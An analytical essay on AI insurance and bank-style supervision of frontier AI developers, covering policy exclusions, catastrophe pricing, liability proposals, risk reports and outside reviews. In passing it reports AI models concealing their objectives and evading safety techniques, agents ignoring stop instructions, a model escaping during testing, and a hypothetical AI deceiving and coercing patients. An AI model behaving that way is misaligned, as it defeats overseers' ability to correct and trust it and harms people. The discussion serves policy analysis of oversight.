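Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, researchers at the RAND Corporation, spent much of 2026 reading the policy wording that American insurers had filed with state regulators. They sorted the market into three groups, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026).

One group of insurers excludes AI losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI. An executive sued by shareholders for exaggerating the company's AI abilities would have no cover under it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the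 exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that another company's content came from an AI.

Other insurers sell AI cover openly. Munich Re, for example, insures companies against a model's poor performance, invented facts and biased decisions. But the largest group of insurers has taken no position on AI, so their customers may have to go to court to find out whether they are covered.

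AI exclusions are spreading quickly. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* cites an insurance marketplace that counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 had taken effect. The same insurer can appear in many states, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. RAND had no data on how many insurers use the ISO wording. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI damages. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

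Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worries that this retreat will slow the adoption of AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), he proposes four policy changes to build a strong American market for AI insurance. That goal can conflict with preventing catastrophes, since cheap and easy cover could speed up the use of unsafe systems.

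In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think that fears that AI risks will be uninsurable will prove exaggerated. They expect AI insurance to develop like cyber insurance, which grew from a few small policies into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That seems plausible for ordinary losses, but the largest losses would far exceed the coverage insurers now offer.

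| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Maximum cover under a policy from the AI insurer AIUC | 50 |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 | up to 300 |
| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books | 1,500 |
| Insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 32,500 |
| Direct damage in a hypothetical AI catastrophe | 100,000 |

The first figure comes from NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer*. The second comes from *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, which also cites another person familiar with OpenAI's policy who put the amount much lower. Anthropic has reportedly used some of its own money for its settlement, according to EconoFact. Trout and colleagues give the last figure as an illustration. They think such a catastrophe could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it slowed the economy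 and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic similarly warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list even remote dangers in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. But the table suggests that Anthropic is right about capacity. The company also said that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its exposure includes uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate customers without any upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

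### Why past claims are a poor guide

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes the lack of historical data as the main obstacle to insuring AI. The existing data mostly concern harms that aren't catastrophic. RAND looked at 249 lawsuits over generative AI and found that 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer could learn something from these records about the cost of a copyright claim, but very little about an AI system that shuts down a power grid.

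The technology also changes faster than claims arrive. AI agents are systems that plan and take actions with little human oversight, and Trout and colleagues note that the length of task they can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks eight times as long after one year and 64 times as long after two. An insurer that uses claims from 2025 to price a policy for 2027 is therefore relying on data from agents that could handle only much shorter tasks. Hurricane modellers, by contrast, have more than a century of records of a hazard that changes slowly.

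A third difficulty is that many losses could happen together. More than 80% of business deployments rely on three model providers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten, costing $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. But if 270 of the businesses use the same model and a flaw in it leads to a full claim from each, the insurer owes $2.7 billion.

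RAND found that losses could also pile up through what it calls a legal shock. If a court rules that a common way of using AI is illegal, thousands of companies could face claims at once for things they did years earlier. Asbestos insurers had a similar experience.

### Test scores and invented disasters

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use safety tests to make up for much of the missing claims history. An insurer would test an AI agent before covering it, and charge less if the agent made fewer harmful mistakes or had better safeguards.

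Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. In 10,000 test runs, it makes two harmful mistakes that would each cost $5,000. The insurer can expect about 20 mistakes a year, costing $100,000. Two mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true annual cost could reasonably be anywhere from about $12,000 to $360,000. The insurer can still start setting a price from this estimate, and more tests would narrow the range.

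Insurers can't price catastrophes from test results alone. If an agent causes no disaster in 10,000 tests, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the chance of a disaster is below about 3 in 10,000 for each task. Businesses might use the same agent for 100 million tasks a year, so the tests can't rule out thousands of disasters a year. Insurers can look for early signs of trouble, such as an agent ignoring instructions to stop, but they have to judge how often such behaviour would lead to a disaster.

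Test scores may also become less reliable. Anthropic said in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Once scores affect premiums, developers also have a reason to train models to score well on the tests. Similarly, German banks' risk estimates became too optimistic once those estimates affected capital requirements.

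For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues want insurers and modelling firms to write catastrophe scenarios. An insurer could estimate what it would owe if one provider's model failed for every customer on the same day. It would need to know which customers use which model, but not how likely the failure is. The insurer could then limit its total exposure to each provider, as terrorism insurers limit the cover they sell around a likely target.

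Such limits would keep the insurer solvent but make cover scarce. If the insurer in the example accepted no more than $500 million of exposure to any one provider, it could cover only 50 of each provider's customers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. They think that if insurers share incident data and agree on standards, the industry could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 to companies that use AI agents. They expect society-wide disasters to require special arrangements, such as a mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

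Many of the people behind these proposals would benefit from a larger AI insurance market. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Other co-authors include Romanosky of RAND and employees of the insurers Generali and QBE, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, being listed as an author doesn't mean agreeing with everything in it.

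### When does insurance prevent harm?

Trout's separate article on frontier AI asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can inspect a customer, charge more for bad practices, refuse cover or pay for safety research. (Trout finished this research before joining AIUC, which didn't fund it.)

Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm only where something already stops companies from taking enough care. The standard example is a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the damages it might owe, but frontier AI developers have other reasons to take too little care. They are racing each other for customers. A developer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use the results for free. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

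Insurers have solved the research problem before. A few large American car insurers set up an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash. The insurers had a shared interest in fewer injuries and were few enough to cooperate, whereas millions of drivers could hardly have organised this.

According to Trout, insurance prevents the most harm when accidents are rare, very costly and hurt people who aren't customers. Customers can stop buying a chatbot that gives them bad advice, so its developer has a reason to fix it even without an insurer. If a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, the victims can't put that kind of pressure on the developer. An insurer also has more reason to inspect a developer closely when one accident could cost the insurer hundreds of millions of dollars.

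Trout's best evidence comes from pollution insurance. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to buy a form of insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small ones with poor records, and pollution fell. Another team found that underground fuel tanks leaked at least 20% less often after Michigan stopped paying for clean-ups and left owners to buy private insurance. Insurance covering smaller, routine pollution seems to have had little effect or made it worse.

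These results show that insurance can make companies more careful, but fuel tanks are a much easier case than AI. Tanks have leaked thousands of times, engineers know what causes the leaks, and an inspector can find a rusty tank before it fails.

### Two ways to require insurance

Shavell's argument about judgment-proof parties implies that developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, so Trout compares two kinds of insurance mandate. The limits in the table are illustrative.

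| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many AI companies | A few frontier developers |
| Accidents covered | Most kinds, including routine ones | Only catastrophes |
| Limit for each company | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can a company insure itself through its own subsidiary? | Yes | No |
| Likely insurer | Many competing insurers | One specialist, ideally a mutual owned by the developers |

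Trout prefers the narrow mandate. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that uses up its whole $100 million limit. The expected loss is then $1 million a year. If the capital backing that limit costs the insurer 6% a year, the premium is about $7 million. A team of engineers able to inspect a frontier developer properly might cost more than that, so the insurer would probably rely on a questionnaire instead.

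With a $2 billion limit, the same calculation gives a premium of $140 million for one developer. If five developers share the same $2 billion of capital, each pays about $44 million, and the insurer collects $220 million in total, which could pay for serious inspections and some safety research. If accidents are independent, two of the five developers would have accidents in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. If all five used the same flawed training method, the capital could run out much sooner.

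The narrow mandate bars pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the firm that owns them. A developer that pays premiums to its own captive moves money within the same group, and nobody outside has a reason to inspect it. In a mutual with five equal members, each would bear $400 million of a $2 billion loss, whichever member caused it. Members would therefore want to know if another was taking too few precautions. They would also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would.

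American nuclear operators monitor each other in a similar way, but they rarely compete for the same customers. AI developers do, so they may be reluctant to let a rival's staff examine their unreleased models. They might also prefer a lenient mutual. Independent inspectors who work only for the mutual would help protect developers' secrets, but the members would still choose the mutual's managers and could choose lenient ones.

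The insurer's effect on safety also depends on liability law. Under a negligence rule, courts usually compare a company's behaviour with normal practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry could then lose money by discovering a better safety method, because developers that didn't adopt it would start losing lawsuits. Under strict liability, the insurer benefits from anything that prevents an accident. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, co-written by the law professor Gabriel Weil, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

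Even with a $2 billion limit, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $1 trillion. Suppose it can pay either to cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% or to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%.

| $ million a year | Saving to the insurer | Saving to society |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer $2 billion accidents | 10 | 10 |
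| Fewer $1 trillion accidents | 1 | 500 |

The insurer would choose the first precaution, although the second is worth 50 times as much to society. Raising the limit narrows the gap but requires capital that insurers may not have.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers could make AI much safer. People once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff's Institute for Law & AI article concludes that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' overall risk. Insurers had trouble working out which security measures prevented losses, and attackers kept changing their methods. Earlier research by Schwarcz, Wolff and a colleague also found that lawyers handling a breach often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case victims' lawyers obtained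 the report. As a result, insurers lost information that could have prevented the next breach.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, gives a more favorable account of this record. It credits cyber insurers with improving security at many companies by asking detailed questions and giving discounts for good safeguards. Both accounts could be partly right, since a questionnaire may lead a company to back up its data but do little to stop a skilled attacker.

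Trout replies that the low limits and exclusions in most cyber policies gave insurers little reason to spend much on prevention. An insurer that teaches a customer to be safer may also lose that customer to a cheaper rival. A specialist insurer that covered a few developers for billions of dollars each would have much more to lose and could keep the benefits of its prevention work. Trout adds that the few insurers that sell large cyber policies invest in detailed models and prevention.

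This reply is fairly convincing that a large policy gives an insurer a reason to find out whether a model is safe. It is less convincing that the insurer could find out, because if the developer's own researchers can't tell, the insurer's engineers probably can't either. Trout accepts that insurers misprice risks they haven't imagined, as they did with terrorism before the attacks of September 11, 2001, but notes that governments and markets didn't foresee those attacks either.

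### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising money from the world's financial markets, which have much more of it than insurers do. Investors would buy AI catastrophe bonds, which would work like those for hurricanes.

A hurricane bond can use air pressure as its trigger, but no instrument measures an AI disaster. If an AI agent empties thousands of bank accounts, investors might blame the bank's weak security or a criminal who misused the agent. An independent panel could decide whether the bond is triggered, but it might take months. Investors would probably want a high return because, as with a terrorism bond, the same disaster might also lower the value of their shares.

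The bond's price could indicate how likely investors think a disaster is, but that estimate depends on how much they charge for taking the risk. Suppose investors want $50 million a year to put $500 million at risk. If they demand five times their expected loss, as in the hurricane example, they think the chance of a disaster is about 2% a year. If they demand ten times because the risk is unfamiliar, the same price implies only 1%. A rise in one developer's bond price relative to its rivals' would be more informative, and would give that developer a reason to reduce its risk.

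No bond can price human extinction, because investors have no reason to care about repayment if they will be dead. Levine (2025) says in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that liability has the same problem, because nobody would be left to sue if AI wiped out humanity.

### Making developers pay for each other's accidents

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that the developer that causes a catastrophe pay until it runs out of money, and that the other frontier developers then pay the rest. If five developers had $50 billion each and one caused $150 billion of damage, it would pay its $50 billion and the other four would pay $25 billion each.

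Under Friedman's proposal, a careful developer could lose half its assets because of a reckless competitor, so it would have a strong reason to report dangerous practices and press for common safety rules. It might know about the danger long before a regulator did. The second layer of American nuclear insurance also makes companies pay for each other's accidents, but it caps what each owes.

The same feature makes the proposal hard to accept, because a careful developer would pay for accidents it may have had no power to prevent. Governments would probably have to give developers the right to inspect each other and exempt this cooperation from competition law. They would also have to decide who counts as a frontier developer, since a company just outside the definition would pay nothing for the others' accidents. Victims could never collect more than the industry was worth, which might be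 much less after a catastrophe.

### Charging for near misses

Courts can't collect damages after the worst disasters, so in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that a developer should pay for that risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit patients. The patients' injuries are limited, but the system has shown that it will harm people to reach its goal.

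Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer and its insurers could pay only $50 billion of that. The expected unpaid damage is 0.1% of $950 billion, or $950 million. If the developer can expect two smaller accidents with the same cause, a court could add $475 million to the damages for each. The developer would then expect to pay an extra $950 million, which it could avoid by fixing the underlying problem before any accident.

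American courts couldn't easily do this under current law. They usually reserve extra damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that these damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, the extra charge in the example would be more than 47 times that amount. Legislatures could change the rules on when courts award extra damages, but not the constitutional limit.

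The calculation also depends on the 0.1% figure, which a judge or jury would have to estimate from conflicting expert testimony. An estimate ten times too high would add $4.75 billion to each award and could drive a fairly safe developer out of business. Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses, so the law would need strict reporting rules and protection for employees who report accidents.

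If insurance covered these charges, the insurer would have a reason to pay for precautions against trillion-dollar accidents, a risk it would otherwise mostly ignore. But this works only if the dangerous system has smaller accidents first, because a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never trigger a charge.

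## Could AI developers be supervised as banks and insurers are?

A bank supervisor can demand more capital, order changes or close a bank before anyone has lost money, whereas a court can make an AI developer pay only after an accident. Several proposals would apply parts of bank supervision to AI developers, and the developers have already adopted voluntary versions of a few of them.

### Capital against misaligned models

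A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed that developers hold a reserve against the risk that their models are misaligned (pursuing goals nobody intended). The reserve would be a percentage of token revenue, the money customers pay to use a model, and the percentage would rise with the danger, as risk weights do. The figures are illustrative, and the last column applies them to a developer with $60 billion of token revenue a year.

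| Type of model | What outsiders can verify | Reserve, % of token revenue | Reserve, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and specialised | Formal proofs cover over 80% of its outputs | 1–3 | 0.6–1.8 |
| General frontier model | It passed standard tests and outside attempts to break it | 5–10 | 3–6 |
| Highly capable "black box" | Very little | 20–35 or more | 12–21 or more |

One objection is that banks hold capital because their failures cause financial losses, while the worst harms people fear from AI aren't financial. A $21 billion reserve would be useless after human extinction. The former trader agrees that such harms matter more, but replies that money is probably the only means policymakers have of putting pressure on developers. On this view, the reserve is mainly meant to change behaviour, because investors would see it reducing profits and would prefer developers with safer models.

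The incentive looks weak at these percentages. If money tied up in the reserve costs shareholders 6% a year, moving from a 20% reserve to a 10% one saves the developer in the table $360 million a year, but delaying its products by a month to make them easier to verify could cost it $5 billion in revenue. Higher percentages would strengthen the incentive, but would also give developers more reason to get their models into a lower tier, much as German banks reported lower default risks once doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. The proposal would therefore leave the measurements to independent researchers.

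Token revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. A developer that uses a dangerous model only for its own research earns no token revenue from it, so it would not have to hold a reserve.

A rule closer to bank capital requirements would be based on how developers fund themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If a regulator treated those commitments like debt, Anthropic would look much more like a thinly capitalised bank. More capital would make a developer less likely to cut safety work when money ran short, though it wouldn't make any particular model safer.

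### A tolerable probability of catastrophe

EU insurers must keep their yearly chance of insolvency below 0.5%, and the US nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. An AI regulator could similarly set a limit on the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler and two colleagues argued that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, but that nobody could yet estimate risk reliably. They recommended that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which they can test.

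A simple example shows why the estimates are so poor. To estimate the chance that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, an analyst might multiply four numbers: how many people will try in a year, how often the safeguards will fail, how often the model's help will make the difference, and how often the attack will then succeed. If each number could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 81 times too high or too low. With a best estimate of 1 in 10,000, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 810,000 to about 1 in 120. Experience won't settle the matter either, because it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe at one developer, or 6,000 years at five, to be 95% confident that the yearly chance per developer was below 1 in 10,000.

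Developers' current safety policies mostly use capability thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's. The company crosses it when it sees or expects its models improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. The danger is that AI could soon be improving itself faster than people can check the results.

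Anthropic describes the remaining risk in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. Even a very wide published range of probabilities would be more useful, because outsiders could compare it with other developers' ranges and argue about each number behind it.

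### When a developer judges itself

The best-documented test of a developer's own judgment concerns the same threshold. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't crossed the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with a private version that Anthropic had also prepared. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

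According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

The measurements are too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in itself. METR's separate investigation found that by October Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It matters more that Anthropic told the public it was below its own limit and added only in the private version that it might be above it.

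On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

This is still better than the German banks' record, since outsiders uncovered the banks' optimism only years later. Anthropic gave METR access, and the public learned about the private estimate within about three months. METR had also warned about the problem earlier. METR (2026) agreed with the low-risk conclusion of Anthropic's February report but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is what METR found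 in the autumn.

But METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. The company could refuse individual requests, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report, though it didn't remove anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

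Bank examiners also keep secrets, so Anthropic's reason for secrecy isn't absurd. But an examiner who sees alarming figures can order the bank to act, and the bank can't veto the examiner's findings. METR could only publish its conclusions and ask readers to trust them. Anthropic also writes the thresholds it judges itself against, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the August report had changed some of their definitions.

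### Looking for AI's leverage ratio

A leverage ratio constrains a bank even when the bank's own models show little risk. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a number that outsiders can check without relying on the developer's safety tests.

The measure usually proposed is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the chips and electricity involved are hard to hide. Lawmakers already use it to decide which models need attention. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

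However, Cotra explains that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Suppose both grow fourfold a year, so that their product grows 16-fold. If progress then becomes twice as fast, the product grows 256-fold a year. If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency must grow 64-fold. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year, an equally capable one would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ next year, well below the EU's threshold.

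Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in progress. A supervisor who watched only compute would have noticed nothing unusual in the year when progress roughly doubled.

Compute also covers only half of what a leverage ratio does, because it gives a rough indication of a developer's exposure but doesn't measure its precautions. A regulator could still require a full examination of any developer above a certain level of compute, whatever the developer's own tests showed. Total research spending, including the cost of running models inside the company, would probably be a better threshold, because it would also rise when AI did more of the research.

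### Scenario exercises and permanent supervisors

A developer can run a reverse stress test without estimating any probabilities. It might start by supposing that someone has used its model to make a chemical weapon, then work back to list everything that would have had to go wrong. The list would include a failure of the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. According to the cybersecurity commentary, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. The developer would then ask which other safeguards might have failed in those months, and whether one mistake could disable several of them.

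A supervisor could also give every developer the same scenario, in which the developer discovers that its best internal model has been hiding its aims and must stop using the model that day. Each developer would have to explain how it would keep its security systems running without the model. If they all planned to switch to a competitor's model, the supervisor would learn that the plans couldn't all work, as the European Central Bank learned about banks' rescue plans.

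Someone has to check AI developers' answers, and banking offers a model for this too. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. These teams read internal reports daily or weekly, met managers regularly and asked them to justify particular decisions. Assigning teams of the same size to five frontier developers would take 75 to 100 people, far fewer than the thousands who supervise banks.

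The main argument for permanent supervision is that danger may arise between product releases. Developers do most of their safety testing around a release, but a model that does research inside the company could cause harm, or escape, months before that. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues that supervisors should be able to demand information and to block, delay or reverse a model's deployment. Supervisors might need to examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices, since a copy kept elsewhere would give thieves another target.

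So far, American developers have mostly volunteered access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot study of their internal AI agents in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host evaluators inside the company regardless of what its competitors do, but will accept other measures to slow development only if they accept them too. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a federal order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review before release and gave the government no power to block a launch. The EU's AI Act is stronger on paper, allowing the European Commission to demand documents, test the most capable models and, in serious cases, restrict them.

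Access and legal powers are not enough if supervisors hesitate to use them, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank.

### An industry body under public oversight

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a regulator for AI companies modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American law requires brokerage firms to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

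For AI, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join an industry body. Thomas suggests building this body from the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group whose members in April 2026 included every major American developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. The body could suspend the model if the developer released it without completing them, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

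Compulsory membership is the most valuable part of the proposal. Anthropic weakened its own commitments earlier in the year partly because it saw no sense in binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". A common rule removes the disadvantage of being bound when competitors are not, and a law could let competitors agree on safety standards without breaking competition law.

Two or three AI developers could probably dominate a body with about a dozen members, whereas no single broker can dominate FINRA, which has about 3,000. Thomas would counter this with independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene, and argues that the public can watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands. But the agency would need enough experts of its own to know when the industry's rules were too weak, without having to rely on the companies it was meant to oversee.

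### What six companies agreed with the White House

The United States has chosen something much looser for now. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, and in early December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
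|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of directors check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

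These commitments resemble parts of a bank's own risk management, and they could be useful. A board committee that regularly receives an outsider's findings will find it harder to claim later that nobody warned it. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The companies must also hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum audit standards. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that someone else wrote. Here each company chooses its auditor and sets its own standards, so a clean audit might only show that the company followed its own plans.

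### Outside the perimeter

Any of these systems needs a rule for when supervision begins. The easiest trigger is the release of a product, but that leaves out some of the most important models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the recent progress as a single jump, and that the sustained acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. A better trigger would be the day a developer first lets its own staff use a model, or the start of training.

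Supervising only the largest developers also leaves out companies that build on their work. Open-weight models are even harder to supervise, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and remove its safeguards, and no supervisor can recall the weights once they are published. A reserve based on the developer's token revenue would also miss much of the risk, because other companies would earn the revenue. The supervisor's only good opportunity to act is before publication, when it may not know how people will modify the model.

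International agreement is possible in principle. The Basel Committee has no legal power, yet its members write its standards into their own laws. Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so an agreement would need few parties at first. But fear of foreign competition has already delayed the Basel trading rules in the EU, and governments that see AI as a military race would have much stronger reasons to delay. Regulators can refuse a foreign bank permission to operate in their country, but they can't easily stop people there from downloading a foreign model's open weights.

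### Capture, expertise and speed

Close supervision makes regulatory capture more likely, because supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there. Wills lists ways that bank regulators try to limit capture, including moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examining the same issue at every firm at once.

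These remedies make expertise scarcer. An examiner who has learned how one developer trains its models would have to move on. A researcher who joined the supervisor would give up the chance to work at the leading AI companies for several years, and would want to be paid for it. Thomas proposes paying market salaries from industry fees and borrowing technical staff from the developers to help write the rules. That would solve much of the shortage, but the borrowed staff would be writing rules for the employers they return to.

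Thomas also replies that every system faces capture, and that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. Both points are true, but a captured supervisor can be worse than none if its approval stops people looking for problems. Examining all developers on the same issue seems the most promising protection against capture, because supervisors can check one company's excuses against another's results. It also requires fewer specialists than separate teams covering every subject at every company.

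Speed may be the hardest problem. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later. By then, AI agents could complete tasks about twice as long, according to the estimate that Trout and colleagues cite. Thomas would let minor rule changes, such as updates to a test, take effect immediately, but larger ones would still take months. Permanent supervisors could shorten the delay more than faster rule-making would, because they would see a developer's internal figures as soon as its managers did and wouldn't have to negotiate for access.

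## How does the ruin of a civilisation differ from the insolvency of a firm?

When supervisors act too late to save a bank, somebody else can usually take it over. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary failed in March 2023 along with its American parent. Over a weekend, the Bank of England wrote off investors' capital in the subsidiary and transferred the whole business to HSBC. The old owner had lost the bank for good, which is an absorbing state in ruin theory, but the customers kept their accounts.

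### How authorities deal with a failed bank

Ordinary bankruptcy doesn't work well for banks, because customers need uninterrupted access to their money. Authorities instead use a procedure called resolution, which makes investors bear the losses while the bank's essential services keep running. Britain had no such procedure in the crisis of 2007–09, and the government put £137 billion of public money into the financial sector, according to the Bank of England (2023).

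Suppose a bank has £90 million of assets left after a large loss, but owes £80 million to depositors and £12 million to bondholders, so it is £2 million short. In a bail-in, the authorities cancel the old shares and convert £10 million of the bonds into new shares. The bank now owes £82 million and has £8 million of capital. The bondholders swapped £10 million of claims for shares worth about £8 million, so they bear the £2 million shortfall and the depositors lose nothing.

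A smaller bank might owe all £92 million to depositors and have no bonds to convert. Since July 2025, other banks can be made to help. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to transfer resolution* (2026) explains that the deposit insurance scheme pays first, recovers the money through a levy on the industry, and can ask the Treasury for a loan if it needs more. A payment of £10 million would give this bank £8 million of capital and make a buyer much easier to find.

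Every method depends on somebody outside the bank who is still solvent.

| Method | What happens | Who has to be solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Bail-in | Bonds become shares | Investors who can bear the loss |
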